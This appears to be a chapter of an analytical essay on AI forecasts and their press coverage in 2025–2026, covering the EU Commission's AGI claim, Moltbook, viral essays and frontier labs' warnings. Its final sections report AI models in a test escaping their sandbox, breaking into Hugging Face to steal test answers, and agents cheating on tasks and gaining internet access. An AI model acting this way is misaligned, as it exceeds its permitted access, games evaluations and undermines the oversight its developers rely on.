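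Some readers more sympathetic to the cause wondered who the scenario was for. The first person to reply to Tremlett's thread *AI 2040* (2026), on the effective altruists' forum, doubted that politicians and policymakers knew or cared about such things. Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, is the obvious counterexample, although he came away asking what America could do if China refused to stop. Plan A is at least an attempt to answer that question. Its authors told Axios they recognised that its chances were poor, given a gridlocked Congress and tense relations with China, but Kokotajlo thought it worth recommending even to an audience that would probably not listen.

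## The European Commission's forecast of human reasoning by 2026

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke about AI at a conference on the EU budget on 20 May 2025, the same month that Vance talked about *AI 2027*. She said that when governments negotiated the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but "now we expect this to happen already next year". A campaign group asked the Commission for its evidence. The Commission's answer led scores of scientists to demand a retraction. By then, many newspapers were reporting the opposite, that AI had more or less stopped improving.

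### An example in a budget speech

*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025) devotes only a few lines to AI. The EU plans its spending seven years at a time, and von der Leyen wanted the next plan to be more flexible. Officials had designed the current one in 2019 and 2020 and committed 90% of the money in advance, which left little for a pandemic or a war. AI was her first example of something planners could not foresee, followed by storms, floods and heatwaves.

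The size of the revision mattered more to this argument than the new date. An expectation that shifts by 24 years in about five years is a good reason not to fix spending far ahead, even if the new expectation is also wrong. She used a confident forecast to show that forecasts are unreliable, saying in her next sentence that nobody could determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget.

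She gave no source for either date. The older one, 2050, is close to what AI researchers had been forecasting in surveys. The large 2023 survey still produced an aggregate forecast of 2047, but for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is far more than approaching human reasoning. If the Commission's 2050 came from surveys of this kind, the forecast moved 24 years earlier partly because the milestone had become easier.

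### The request for documents

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, used EU rules on access to documents to ask for the basis for the forecast, and waited about three months for an answer. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission said it had relied on its staff's professional knowledge and a review of the scientific literature. It named four experts: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who had signed the extinction statement in 2023.

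Accounts of the forecast's sources soon left out Bengio. On 10 November 2025, the ICCL published an open letter to von der Leyen from 73 scientists. They wrote that she had relied on statements by Amodei, Huang and Altman, which they called marketing. The Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) quotes the passage, which describes her claim as "unscientific and inaccurate". Most reports of the letter also named only the three executives. Including Bengio would have weakened the charge that the Commission had merely repeated sales talk, since he is a professor and had been warning about advanced AI for two years. But the sourcing would still not have been good, because the Commission relied on four people's opinions rather than a survey of the field, and three of the four ran companies that would profit if governments believed them.

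The ICCL also complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had used a chatbot to help write its reply, because a link in the reply led to an address associated with ChatGPT. The link suggests that an official used ChatGPT to look for material, but not that ChatGPT wrote the text. If the official searched for sources after the ICCL's request arrived, the four names may be a justification put together afterwards rather than what the speechwriter had in mind in May. Only drafts of the speech or emails about it could settle that.

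The signatories asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement, examine companies' claims more carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence. They came from cognitive science, psychology, ethics and sociology as well as computer science, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims*. Within a week, more than 200 people had signed.

### "Approach" becomes "reach"

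The forecast became bolder as people passed it on. Von der Leyen had said that AI would "approach" human reasoning. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), a summary for lawyers and lobbyists, changed this to "would reach human-level reasoning by next year". A news item that saubeidl shared as *Scientists Challenge von der Leyen's AI Timeline Claims in Open Letter* said she had suggested that AI would soon match human intelligence in general. Combs (2025) went furthest in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, describing the disputed remark as one about superintelligence, a word she did not use in the speech. The signatories had used the word themselves to describe the executives' claims, which may explain the confusion.

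Each of these versions is easier to refute than the original. Someone who read only the last one would have thought the president of the Commission expected machines to far surpass human ability within months, and would have found the 73 scientists' anger reasonable.

A spokesperson told reporters that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only noting that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested and that planners should prepare for different scenarios, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. This fairly explains why the sentence was in the speech, but the sentence did contain a prediction for a specific year. The Commission neither withdrew the prediction nor defended it.

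### What the AI Continent plan contains

Critics' more serious complaint was that the same belief was guiding public spending. Kris Shrishak, a technologist at the ICCL, and Abeba Birhane, who runs an AI accountability lab at Trinity College Dublin, objected to the speech. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), they argued that the Commission had built speculation about AGI into its programme for developing European AI.

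The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) says that the next generation of models should bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" that would match human abilities. The sentence appears in the section justifying the plan's most ambitious project, the "AI gigafactories", data centres that would each hold more than 100,000 advanced AI chips, at least four times as many as the best-equipped European supercomputers in the existing programme. The Commission hoped to raise €20 billion from public and private investors for up to five of them. A page later, the plan mentions progress towards AGI again, this time as a reason to help companies find capital.

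The policy came before the speech, which rules out the simplest version of the critics' story, that a careless line in the speech became policy. The Commission published the plan on 9 April 2025, six weeks before von der Leyen spoke to the budget conference, and she had announced the gigafactory fund in Paris in February. The plan also gives no year for AGI. At most, the plan and the speech drew on the same belief, to which the speech added a date.

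It is harder to tell how much the belief influenced the plan. Without its two mentions of AGI, the section would still argue that training leading models takes vast computing power, that Europe has too little of it, and that the pandemic and recent geopolitics had shown the danger of depending on others. These are ordinary reasons for industrial policy, and governments have built steelworks and satellites because of them. Shrishak (2025) unintentionally supports this point in *The EU AI Continent Action Plan*, published the day after the plan. He wrote that the Commission had favoured more data centres and more data since at least 2021, and that the new element was its acceptance of AGI. If the preference for data centres predates the talk of AGI by four years, that talk did not create it, though it may have helped officials argue for a bigger budget.

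Several of the problems that Shrishak and Birhane list have even less to do with AGI. These include an in-house text generator for Commission staff, at about €7 million over three years, and the electricity used by data centres in Ireland, which was 22% of the national total in 2024. Someone could approve of both or object to both, whatever they believe about the prospects of AGI.

### The summer when AI hit a wall

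The signatories of the open letter assumed that AI was in a speculative bubble. This was a common opinion in November 2025, and much of the press had held it since August.

OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August, more than two years after GPT-4. Altman compared using it to talking to an expert with a doctorate, but many users were disappointed. The software that chose between a fast model and a slower, more careful one failed on the first day, some of the charts in OpenAI's presentation were visibly wrong, and users attached to an older model demanded it back. Within a week the New Yorker had published *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport. Newport argued that making models bigger had stopped producing large improvements, that companies had turned to refining existing models, and that people should expect gradual gains. In September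 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had predicted for years that larger models would disappoint, wrote in the New York Times that the "fever dream" of imminent superintelligence was breaking.

That month, a report from a project at MIT found that 95% of organisations were getting no measurable return from generative AI, and newspapers linked it to a fall in technology shares. Altman told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited. In October the Bank of England warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had grown and that the share prices of companies focused on AI looked stretched.

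The reports drew on three kinds of evidence, though readers could easily take them together as news that AI was finished. Only Newport and Marcus were writing about whether the technology was still improving. The MIT project examined whether businesses had made money from AI, using a few dozen interviews, a survey of 153 managers and a review of public projects. Its finding fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations are slow to adopt new tools, and would do so even if the tools were improving every month. The Bank of England was discussing share prices, which can fall even when a technology remains useful, as when investors in Victorian railways lost fortunes on lines that went on carrying passengers for a century.

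Newport and Marcus were right that GPT-5 felt like a smaller step than GPT-4. One reason is that OpenAI had released several models in between, so users compared GPT-5 with a system that was four months old. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete coding tasks about two and a quarter hours long, compared with an hour and a half for OpenAI's best model in April and a few minutes for GPT-4. An increase of half in under four months implies a doubling time of about six months, which is slightly faster than the average since 2019 but slower than the most recent trend. By this measure, progress neither stalled nor sharply accelerated in the summer of 2025.

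A product launch is also a poor guide to what laboratories can do. In July, three weeks before GPT-5 appeared, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an unreleased model had achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. Reporters covered this too, but it made less of an impression than a chatbot that millions of people could try for themselves and find annoying.

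### Both stories at the end of 2026

Von der Leyen's "next year" was 2026, and her forecast was too cautious in mathematics, where AI systems settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The papers that OpenAI released in October are the clearest case, because they dealt with open problems, whose answers no human could have supplied. Coding agents also improved and spread quickly, as *AI 2027* had forecast. Progress did not plateau after August 2025, and people who took Newport's advice to expect gradual gains were badly prepared for the following year.

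It is still unclear whether AI investment is a bubble. Better models make it more likely that AI companies will earn what investors hope, but investors may still have paid too much.

Von der Leyen's sentence is too vague to count as a correct forecast. "Human reasoning" could mean the reasoning of an average adult or of the best specialist, at one task or at all of them, occasionally or every time. "Approach" is vaguer still, since any progress towards human reasoning would count. An enthusiast could have argued on the day of the speech that the models of 2025 already met the description, while a sceptic at the end of 2026 can point to a task that an office junior would manage and an AI agent fails, and argue that AI still doesn't meet it. *AI 2027* and its critics had agreed that AI might stay this uneven, and a forecast about "reasoning" cannot be judged true or false when AI's abilities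 are so mixed.

The term AGI has the same defect. CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary from an American think tank, praised the White House for leaving the term out of its AI Action Plan that July because it has no clear definition. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, showed how widely definitions vary. Amodei described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested one that could turn $100,000 into $1 million, which some shrewd investors could do without meeting Amodei's standard.

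Vagueness also weakens the rebuttal. The signatories called the forecast inaccurate as well as badly sourced, and to call it inaccurate they needed a definition of human reasoning as much as von der Leyen did. According to CADE's summary, they also said that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. But in November 2025 the olympiad results and six years of METR's measurements did offer some support. A sceptic could fairly have objected that these data did not prove the trend would continue.

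Salvaggio's own best evidence had a similar weakness. He cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% of 475 researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Because the question didn't cover when AGI might arrive, a researcher could doubt that bigger versions of existing models would be enough, expect somebody to invent the missing part by 2027, and still be among the 76%. The title of Salvaggio's article says most researchers reject the idea that AGI is imminent, which goes beyond what they were asked.

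The critics were right about the Commission's sources but, at least for mathematics, wrong about where AI was going. The opinions of three chief executives and a professor were a weak basis for an official forecast. People could see this as soon as the Commission named its experts, and later developments in AI did not strengthen that basis. A一 poorly supported prediction can still come true by luck, or because the people behind it knew something they couldn't publish. Executives who had seen unreleased models may well have had such knowledge.

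The critics also made errors, despite their credentials. The signatories included two members of the United Nations' advisory body on AI and many people who study how humans think. Their expertise helps in judging whether a machine reasons as people do, but much less in predicting how many hard problems it will solve in a year, where their record was no better than the executives'.

The Commission could have made the same case for a flexible budget by citing METR's trend for coding tasks and adding that nobody knew how long it would last. Readers could have checked the trend in 2025 and again in 2026.

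Von der Leyen returned to the subject on 16 September 2026, in her annual address to the European Parliament. She called on Europe to "pace the frontier", which Euronews reported under the headline *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026), and planned to bring the leading American labs together to discuss the risks of their models. Machines were by then proving theorems that nobody else could prove, but she said that Europe did not have to develop the most advanced AI to gain the most from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from the year before. The gigafactories had been meant to help Europe lead the next wave of models.

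## Moltbook and the viral essays of early 2026

In the autumn of 2025, newspaper readers could easily have concluded that AI had stalled. By the end of February 2026, they had read that AI agents had founded a religion, that most office work might disappear within five years, and that AI could wreck the American economy by 2028. All three stories began as online posts, spread through Elon Musk's social network X, and became news within days. The prediction about the economy coincided with a sharp fall in share prices.

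### A social network for AI agents

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. Its founder, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht, wanted a discussion site like Reddit where AI agents would write the posts and humans would only watch. He intended it for agents running on OpenClaw (previously Clawdbot, then Moltbot), which the software engineer Peter Steinberger had released the previous November. According to The New World, users could give OpenClaw access to their email, social media or even bank accounts and direct it through a chat app.

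The site soon claimed more than 1.6 million agents, according to The Week's *Moltbook*. Some swapped advice on automating Android phones. One complained about its human, another claimed to have a sister, and several took up a lobster-based religion called Crustafarianism. Reporters paid more attention to the sinister posts. An agent named "evil" announced "We are the new gods", and another wanted private spaces where "not even the humans" could read the conversation.

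Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called Moltbook "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. ("Takeoff" means the start of an intelligence explosion.) Fortune (2026) reported that Musk answered one of Karpathy's posts with "Just the very early stages of the singularity". Musk also replied "Yeah" when the entrepreneur Bill Lee wrote "We're in the singularity".

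Karpathy, though enthusiastic, called the site a "dumpster fire" and wrote that he didn't know whether the agents were turning into a coordinated "skynet", the hostile network in the Terminator films. The Associated Press (2026) treated this as backtracking, but calling the site a mess doesn't contradict his earlier comparison to science fiction.

Some press reports soon dropped the qualifications. iPhone in Canada's *Elon Musk Warns Viral AI-Only Social Network Moltbook is ‘the Singularity’* (2026) kept "very early stages" in the text but not in the headline. The New World quoted Karpathy without "recently", implying that Moltbook was the most incredible such thing he had ever seen. The full headline of Entrepreneur's *‘We Are the New Gods’* described the bots as "plotting against humans". Axios' *No humans needed* (2026) was more careful and explained that humans had built the agents and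 were directing them, although it ended with Musk's "Yeah".

Fortune warned on 2 February that people, or bots following people's prompts, might have written the most sensational posts on Moltbook. On 6 February the Associated Press reported that some people appeared to be role-playing as AI. The site made this easy because anyone with the right key could post in an agent's name, one person could run hundreds of agents, and nothing stopped an operator from posting thousands of times a minute. Moltbook went offline on 1 February after a security breach, and every agent had to log in again when the site came back.

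The 1.6 million registrations are therefore a poor measure of how many agents were active, and a reader could not tell whether "evil" was a program acting alone, a program obeying its owner or a person having fun. Even a post written by a model would be weak evidence of a plot, since models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about robots rebelling. Cohney (2026), in *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI*, called the site "digital theatre".

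In *No, the human-robot singularity isn't here*, a Guardian article on bots and political power, Woolley (2026) denied that the singularity had arrived but still wanted action to govern AI. His subject fits what people learned about Moltbook better than Musk's remark does. A person who can pass for hundreds of independent voices can fake public support for a candidate or a law, whether or not any of those voices has a mind. Collins and Boulos, in *What we can learn about AI from Moltbook*, likewise complained that sensational coverage obscured more ordinary risks. The most obvious was security, because people were connecting agents that could read their email to a site full of strangers' instructions.

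### "Something Big Is Happening"

Matt Shumer, who runs the AI start-up OthersideAI, posted his essay on X on 10 February. He had written it for his parents over Super Bowl weekend because he could find nothing both accurate and easy to follow, according to TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026). He compared the moment to February 2020, when most people had not yet noticed the pandemic.

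Shumer's main evidence was his own job. On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and Shumer wrote, "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job." He expected lawyers, accountants, doctors and writers to go through the same thing. He wrote that the people building AI said this would take one to five years, and that he thought "less" was more likely.

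In the essay, Shumer told a version of that story without using the word "singularity". He argued that AI companies had concentrated on programming because a model that writes good software can help build the next model. OpenAI similarly called its new Codex "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". Mollick (2026), in *The Shape of the Thing*, took that line as a sign that the companies were actively pursuing recursive self-improvement.

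Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* reported early on that Shumer's essay had 33 million views and 53,000 likes. *The week the AI scare turned real* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the view count had passed 55 million by 12 February and reached 85 million by the end of the month. These figures come from X, whose metrics New York magazine called "not-always-reliable" in an interview with Shumer. X counts a view when the post appears on a user's screen, and can count the same person twice, so the view count does not show how many people read the 5,000-word essay.

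The essay's 85 million views certainly overstate the number of people it persuaded. Mediaite's figures give one like for every 620 views, and people like posts for many reasons. Nahman, in *#256*, describes reading the essay in bed with her chest tightening, and then wrote a critical reply to it. Her reading counted as a view, but by the time she had finished writing she probably didn't agree with the essay. Measuring how many readers changed their minds takes an experiment, and researchers have since run several on stories of this kind.

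Fortune published an adapted version of the essay and then a rebuttal by its AI editor, *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers* (Kahn, 2026). Kahn accepted that AI would transform office work by 2029 but thought programming was a special case, because bad code often fails to run and agents can test it automatically. Companies can therefore train models on huge numbers of attempts without a human marking them, whereas there is no such test for a lawyer's brief. Large companies also have to deal with old computer systems, regulators and lawsuits, which mostly don't affect a programmer at a start-up.

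This is a good argument about speed, though Kahn overstated one part of it. He cited an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks on which the automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, and inferred that an automated check might be wrong in a third of cases. But the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. By the same reasoning, a human reviewer would be wrong in 29% of cases, and companies already rely on human reviewers.

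Gary Marcus was harsher. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, he called the essay "weaponized hype" and objected that it offered no data on reliability. Shumer had cited METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, but had not mentioned that the headline figure is for tasks the AI gets right only half the time, which would matter to an employer. METR's stricter measure, which requires an 80% success rate, gives much shorter tasks but has improved at a similar rate. Because of the omission, the essay overstated how useful the models were in February more than how fast they were improving.

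Marcus also recalled that Shumer had exaggerated the abilities of one of his own models. Shumer sold AI products, and some readers suspected that AI had written much of the essay.

Shumer dropped one caveat and a later reporter dropped another. By March, Fortune was summarising the essay as a "prediction of just 18 months left for knowledge work". In the passage that made him famous, Shumer had given a range and a hunch, but no figure of 18 months. Meanwhile, he was softening his message. He told CNBC that his core point was that workers should start using and experimenting with AI, according to Wikipedia's article *Something Big Is Happening*, and he told New York magazine that he hadn't been trying to scare anyone.

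Shumer's defenders could point out that he had drawn attention to something real. Causey, a commentator, recommended the essay alongside METR's data, which he thought showed a change of pace, and joked about people who had said the previous summer that AI had stalled. Chilson and Frazier (2026) considered the essay irresponsible, but even they agreed in *Something big is happening in AI* that AI could now complete long, complex tasks at record speed. Anyone who had stopped following AI after GPT-5 would have learned more from Shumer's essay than from another article saying that progress had plateaued.

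### A memo from 2028

On Sunday 22 February, the investment newsletter Citrini Research posted "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a fictional memo dated 30 June 2028. In the text, Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index is 38% below its peak of October 2026. AI has not disappointed anyone. It has worked so well that it has ruined its customers:

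1. Coding agents let companies build software they used to rent, or threaten to, so software firms have to cut their prices.
2. Those firms lay off staff and spend the savings on AI. Other employers of office workers do the same.
3. Professionals who lose their jobs drive taxis or deliver food, and spend less. The best-paid tenth of Americans account for more than half of consumer spending, so sales suffer badly.
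4. Companies with falling sales replace more of their staff with AI, which has improved in the meantime, and the cycle repeats.
5. Software companies default on their loans. The losses reach life insurers, and homeowners with excellent credit records begin to struggle with their mortgages.

Citrini called this "a feedback loop with no natural brake". The loop resembles Good's intelligence explosion, except that payroll savings drive it instead of research. Alap Shah, who suggested the idea, published his companion pieces in a series called the Intelligence Explosion.

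The argument is weakest between the third and fourth steps. In Citrini's example, a company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its workers lose $30 million, but AI suppliers gain $15 million and the company keeps the other $15 million or passes it on in lower prices. For total demand to collapse, the recipients of that $30 million must leave most of it unspent. The memo says the gains go to the owners of computing power, and rich people do save a larger share of their income, so demand could weaken. But in the memo's scenario, AI agents also save households money on insurance, house sales and deliveries, and the memo barely accounts for what households might do with those savings.

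Two days later Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied with *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026). Its best-known statistic was an 11% rise in demand for software engineers over a year. That counts against Shumer's account but proves little against Citrini's, in which the worst job losses come in 2027. The paper's other argument, that limited energy and computing power would act as a brake, is more damaging because Citrini said no brake of that kind existed. Bank of America also said Citrini's story was inconsistent with economic theory, and the newsletter writer Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calculated that it required the economy to change 10 to 12 times faster than it ever had.

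### The Monday after

The memo spread before anyone had rebutted it. Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, shared it with the comment "And you think I'm bearish." ForkLog later counted 24.4 million views. On Monday 23 February the Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points, or 1.66%, and shares in some companies fell much further. The falls below are from Vlastelica and Ford's Bloomberg report that day, *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*.

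| Company | Fall | Role in Citrini's story |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13% | None |
| DoorDash | At least 6% | Loses customers to dozens of cheap rivals |
| American Express | At least 6% | Loses well-paid cardholders and card fees |
| KKR and Blackstone | At least 6% | Exposed to software companies' bad debts |
| Mastercard and Visa | At least 4% | Lose fees when AI agents pay by other means |

IBM had its worst day since 2000, but Citrini did little to cause it. That Monday, Anthropic announced that its coding tool could help to modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers. Nassim Taleb, the author of *The Black Swan*, had also warned of bankruptcies among software companies, and fears about AI had been pushing shares down for weeks.

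The other rows are harder to explain without the memo. Food delivery, credit cards and private lending have little in common except that Citrini had named companies in all three the day before. The memo probably moved those shares. No one knows how much of the Dow's 1.66% fall it caused, and falls of that size are not rare.

Press accounts differed on how far the article was to blame for the fall in the market. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that a self-published story might, for the first time, be partly to blame for such a fall. The Independent's *Doomsday AI report goes viral* (2026) said the article had "caused stock prices to tumble". The second sentence of Citrini's preface was "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction", and some outlets repeated it. Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) instead ran the headline "S&P 500 to drop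 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028".

A fall in prices doesn't show that investors believed the story, either. Claudio Irigoyen, an economist at Bank of America, compared the episode to a bank run that starts with a false rumour. A customer who trusts the bank may still withdraw her money because she expects everyone else to, and a shareholder who found Citrini's memo absurd could sell DoorDash on Monday morning for the same reason. Laks Ganapathi, who runs the research firm Unicus, told Lichtenberg that her firm had published a very similar forecast in mid-January. That forecast caused no comparable stir, which suggests that the memo's fame mattered at least as much as its reasoning.

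Then on Thursday Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, announced that he was cutting about 4,000 jobs, some 40% of the workforce, because "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company". Shumer told his followers that this was only the beginning. Lichtenberg's headline said that the scare had "turned real", though Mollick thought AI was probably a cover for cuts that Block wanted to make anyway. Block's shares rose by nearly 14% the next day. Even chief executives who didn't believe Citrini's memo could conclude that investors may reward layoffs more if the boss says AI made them possible.

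### Putting off decisions, or rushing them

Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, was already worried about such stories in 2024, when he wrote in TIME that the focus on apocalypse "robs most of us of our agency" (*We're Focusing on the Wrong Kind of AI Apocalypse*). Head teachers and office managers already have to decide how pupils and staff should use AI, even if they decide to wait. But they may see no reason to act if they believe that AI will either save or destroy everyone and that only a few executives and officials can affect the outcome. The Cato Institute's *The AI Future* makes a similar complaint about legislators, who it says have been "captivated" by reports that AI will become ungovernable by 2027. Cato, a libertarian think tank, generally wants legislators to do less, and it doesn't show what they neglected because of these reports.

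The two essays fit Mollick's description only in part. Shumer told readers to practise with AI and put their finances in order, and Citrini reminded investors that they still had time to check their portfolios. Readers who believed them might act too fast. Morris (2026) warns in *VET*, a framework for judging claims about AI, that stories of very rapid progress may encourage people to take risks with their savings, education or careers. Albert Edwards, an analyst at Société Générale who said Citrini had vindicated him, wrote that if he were 18 he would skip university and become an electrician. That may turn out to be excellent advice, but a teenager who follows it because of a blog post will live with the consequences for years.

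By December 2026 Shumer was right about programming. Agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI wrote most of the code at the leading labs. His guess about other professions looks too early, at least judging by employment. American unemployment was 4.0% in the November jobs report, with hiring stalled, and studies disagreed about whether AI was reducing employment among young people. The range he gave runs to 2031, so he may still be right.

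The same unemployment figure is a weaker test of Citrini's story, in which office jobs become scarce in late 2026 but unemployment does not surge until the following year. Moltbook's agents never demonstrated that they could organise themselves, but *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts that by the summer other agents had, on their own initiative, coordinated to cheat on tasks and get access to the internet.

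## The AI companies' own warnings in the summer of 2026

Matt Shumer and Citrini Research wrote about the most capable AI models but did not build them. From June 2026, companies that build these models published their own warnings, mainly about the danger of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic asked for a way to pause AI development, and more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs asked the US government for something similar. Between these two requests, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. The politicians who responded wrote mainly about the break-in.

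### Anthropic asks for an option to pause

On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It is about full recursive self-improvement, with no human help. "We are not there yet," Favaro and Clark wrote, adding that it might never happen but could come sooner than most institutions were ready for. Many reporters repeated one of its internal company figures, that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May.

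Favaro and Clark described three possible futures. In the first, which they thought unlikely, progress levels off, perhaps because chips or electricity run short or because making models larger cannot give them good research judgement. In the second, which they considered more likely, AI does most of the work while people still choose research directions and judge results. In the third, AI systems build their successors and people mostly check the outcome. The occasional misbehaviour of today's models might then grow from one generation to the next until people lose control, though the models might also find better safety methods than people have.

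Because of this last possibility, they wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic expected to slow or pause its own development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to check on the others. Somebody would also have to decide what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Favaro and Clark acknowledged that this would be difficult. A company can hide a training run more easily than an army can hide a missile silo, and any lab that kept training in secret might take the lead. They thought a pause by one lab would achieve much less, because it would mainly change which company was in front.

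Anthropic asked for the means to pause AI development rather than for a pause itself. Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported the conditions accurately, but its full headline ended with "and urges a global pause on development". Readers who saw only that headline could fairly have asked why Anthropic didn't pause first. Axios left the pause out of its headline, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). The most accurate short version was the subheading of Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, which explained that Anthropic wanted labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown.

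### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident". The company had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Two of them, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, got out of their closed test environment and onto the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and stole the answers to the test.

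Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI later deactivated the prototype. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

The models did not improve themselves or build a successor. They targeted Hugging Face only to get a better score. The incident is still relevant to self-improvement, because a model that steals the answers to one test is a poor choice to design and grade the next one. A company that lets AI build AI has to trust the system doing the building. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Fortune that it would be "insane" to hand over control of the process to a system that wasn't clearly aligned with its makers' intentions.

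### What Altman said and what ABC reported

Four days after the disclosure, the podcast Relentless released the interview in which Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He added that he and his colleagues used to discuss this moment over lunch without taking it seriously.

The ABC News headline, "OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived", is a fair paraphrase, though it omits the word "like". The article's first sentence goes further, attributing to Altman the claim that AI has reached a threshold where "the technology can improve itself", with rapid and perhaps uncontrollable progress to follow. None of the remarks ABC quotes contains that claim. The reporter seems to have looked up the usual meaning of "singularity" and assumed that Altman meant the same, which turned a loose remark into a specific technical claim from somebody in a position to know. The title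 of the accompanying video, ABC News' *OpenAI CEO on AI surpassing human intelligence* (2026), added a second claim and removed the "like" from inside the quotation marks.

In July 2026, Altman may have meant a gradual change that was already under way, as he had thirteen months earlier in *The Gentle Singularity*. In that essay he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was "past the event horizon", the boundary of a black hole beyond which nothing can return, but he expected people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. Fortune (2025) noted at the time that he was not yet describing fully automated self-improvement, and reported that some readers accused him of shameless hype.

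Other reporters tied the remark to the break-in. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in Fortune that it was "easy to see why he might have a point" and went on to describe the hack. The headline also cited an expert's denial that the hack proved a singularity, though Altman had not claimed that it did in any of the quoted remarks. The expert, Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, said that in a real singularity AI would set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. OpenAI's models had been pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

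### Can a model with fixed weights build a better one?

The most detailed rebuttal came from Riemer and Peter (2026), two professors at the University of Sydney, who argued in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* that today's AI cannot make itself smarter. A model's weights stay fixed once a company has trained it, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the experience. A smarter model requires another training run, with new data and tens of thousands of chips. Riemer and Peter accepted that models help with some of this, by generating training data and writing code, but pointed out that people start the process each time.

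They are right about the individual model, but Good's argument only requires a machine to design a better machine, not to change itself. An engineer can write a program that beats her at chess without getting any better at chess herself. Similarly, a model with fixed weights can write the code and run the experiments that produce a stronger successor. If that successor does the same, the result is recursive self-improvement.

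The point that people start each loop is a better objection to Altman's claim that the singularity is already here. It is weak as a prediction, because a person who starts a training run and waits for the result hardly slows it down. It matters more how much of the work in between still needs people. Favaro and Clark wrote that people still had to choose the problems and recognise dead ends, and that Anthropic's engineers could not review code as fast as Claude produced it. This is stronger evidence against Altman's claim than the fixed weights are, and it came from a company that one might have expected to play it down.

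However, fixed weights limit a model's ability to learn from experience. In an interview quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Nick Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but said that AI could not yet learn continually. He compared a current model to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". A researcher who forgot every project would struggle to develop good judgement, although a company can train its next model on records of what the last one did.

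Riemer and Peter also rejected the idea that machines could surpass human intelligence, arguing that humans and machines are not climbing a "single ladder". AI beats nearly everyone at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Chalmers's reply from 2010 applies here too, since machines could become better at designing machines while remaining very bad at tying shoelaces.

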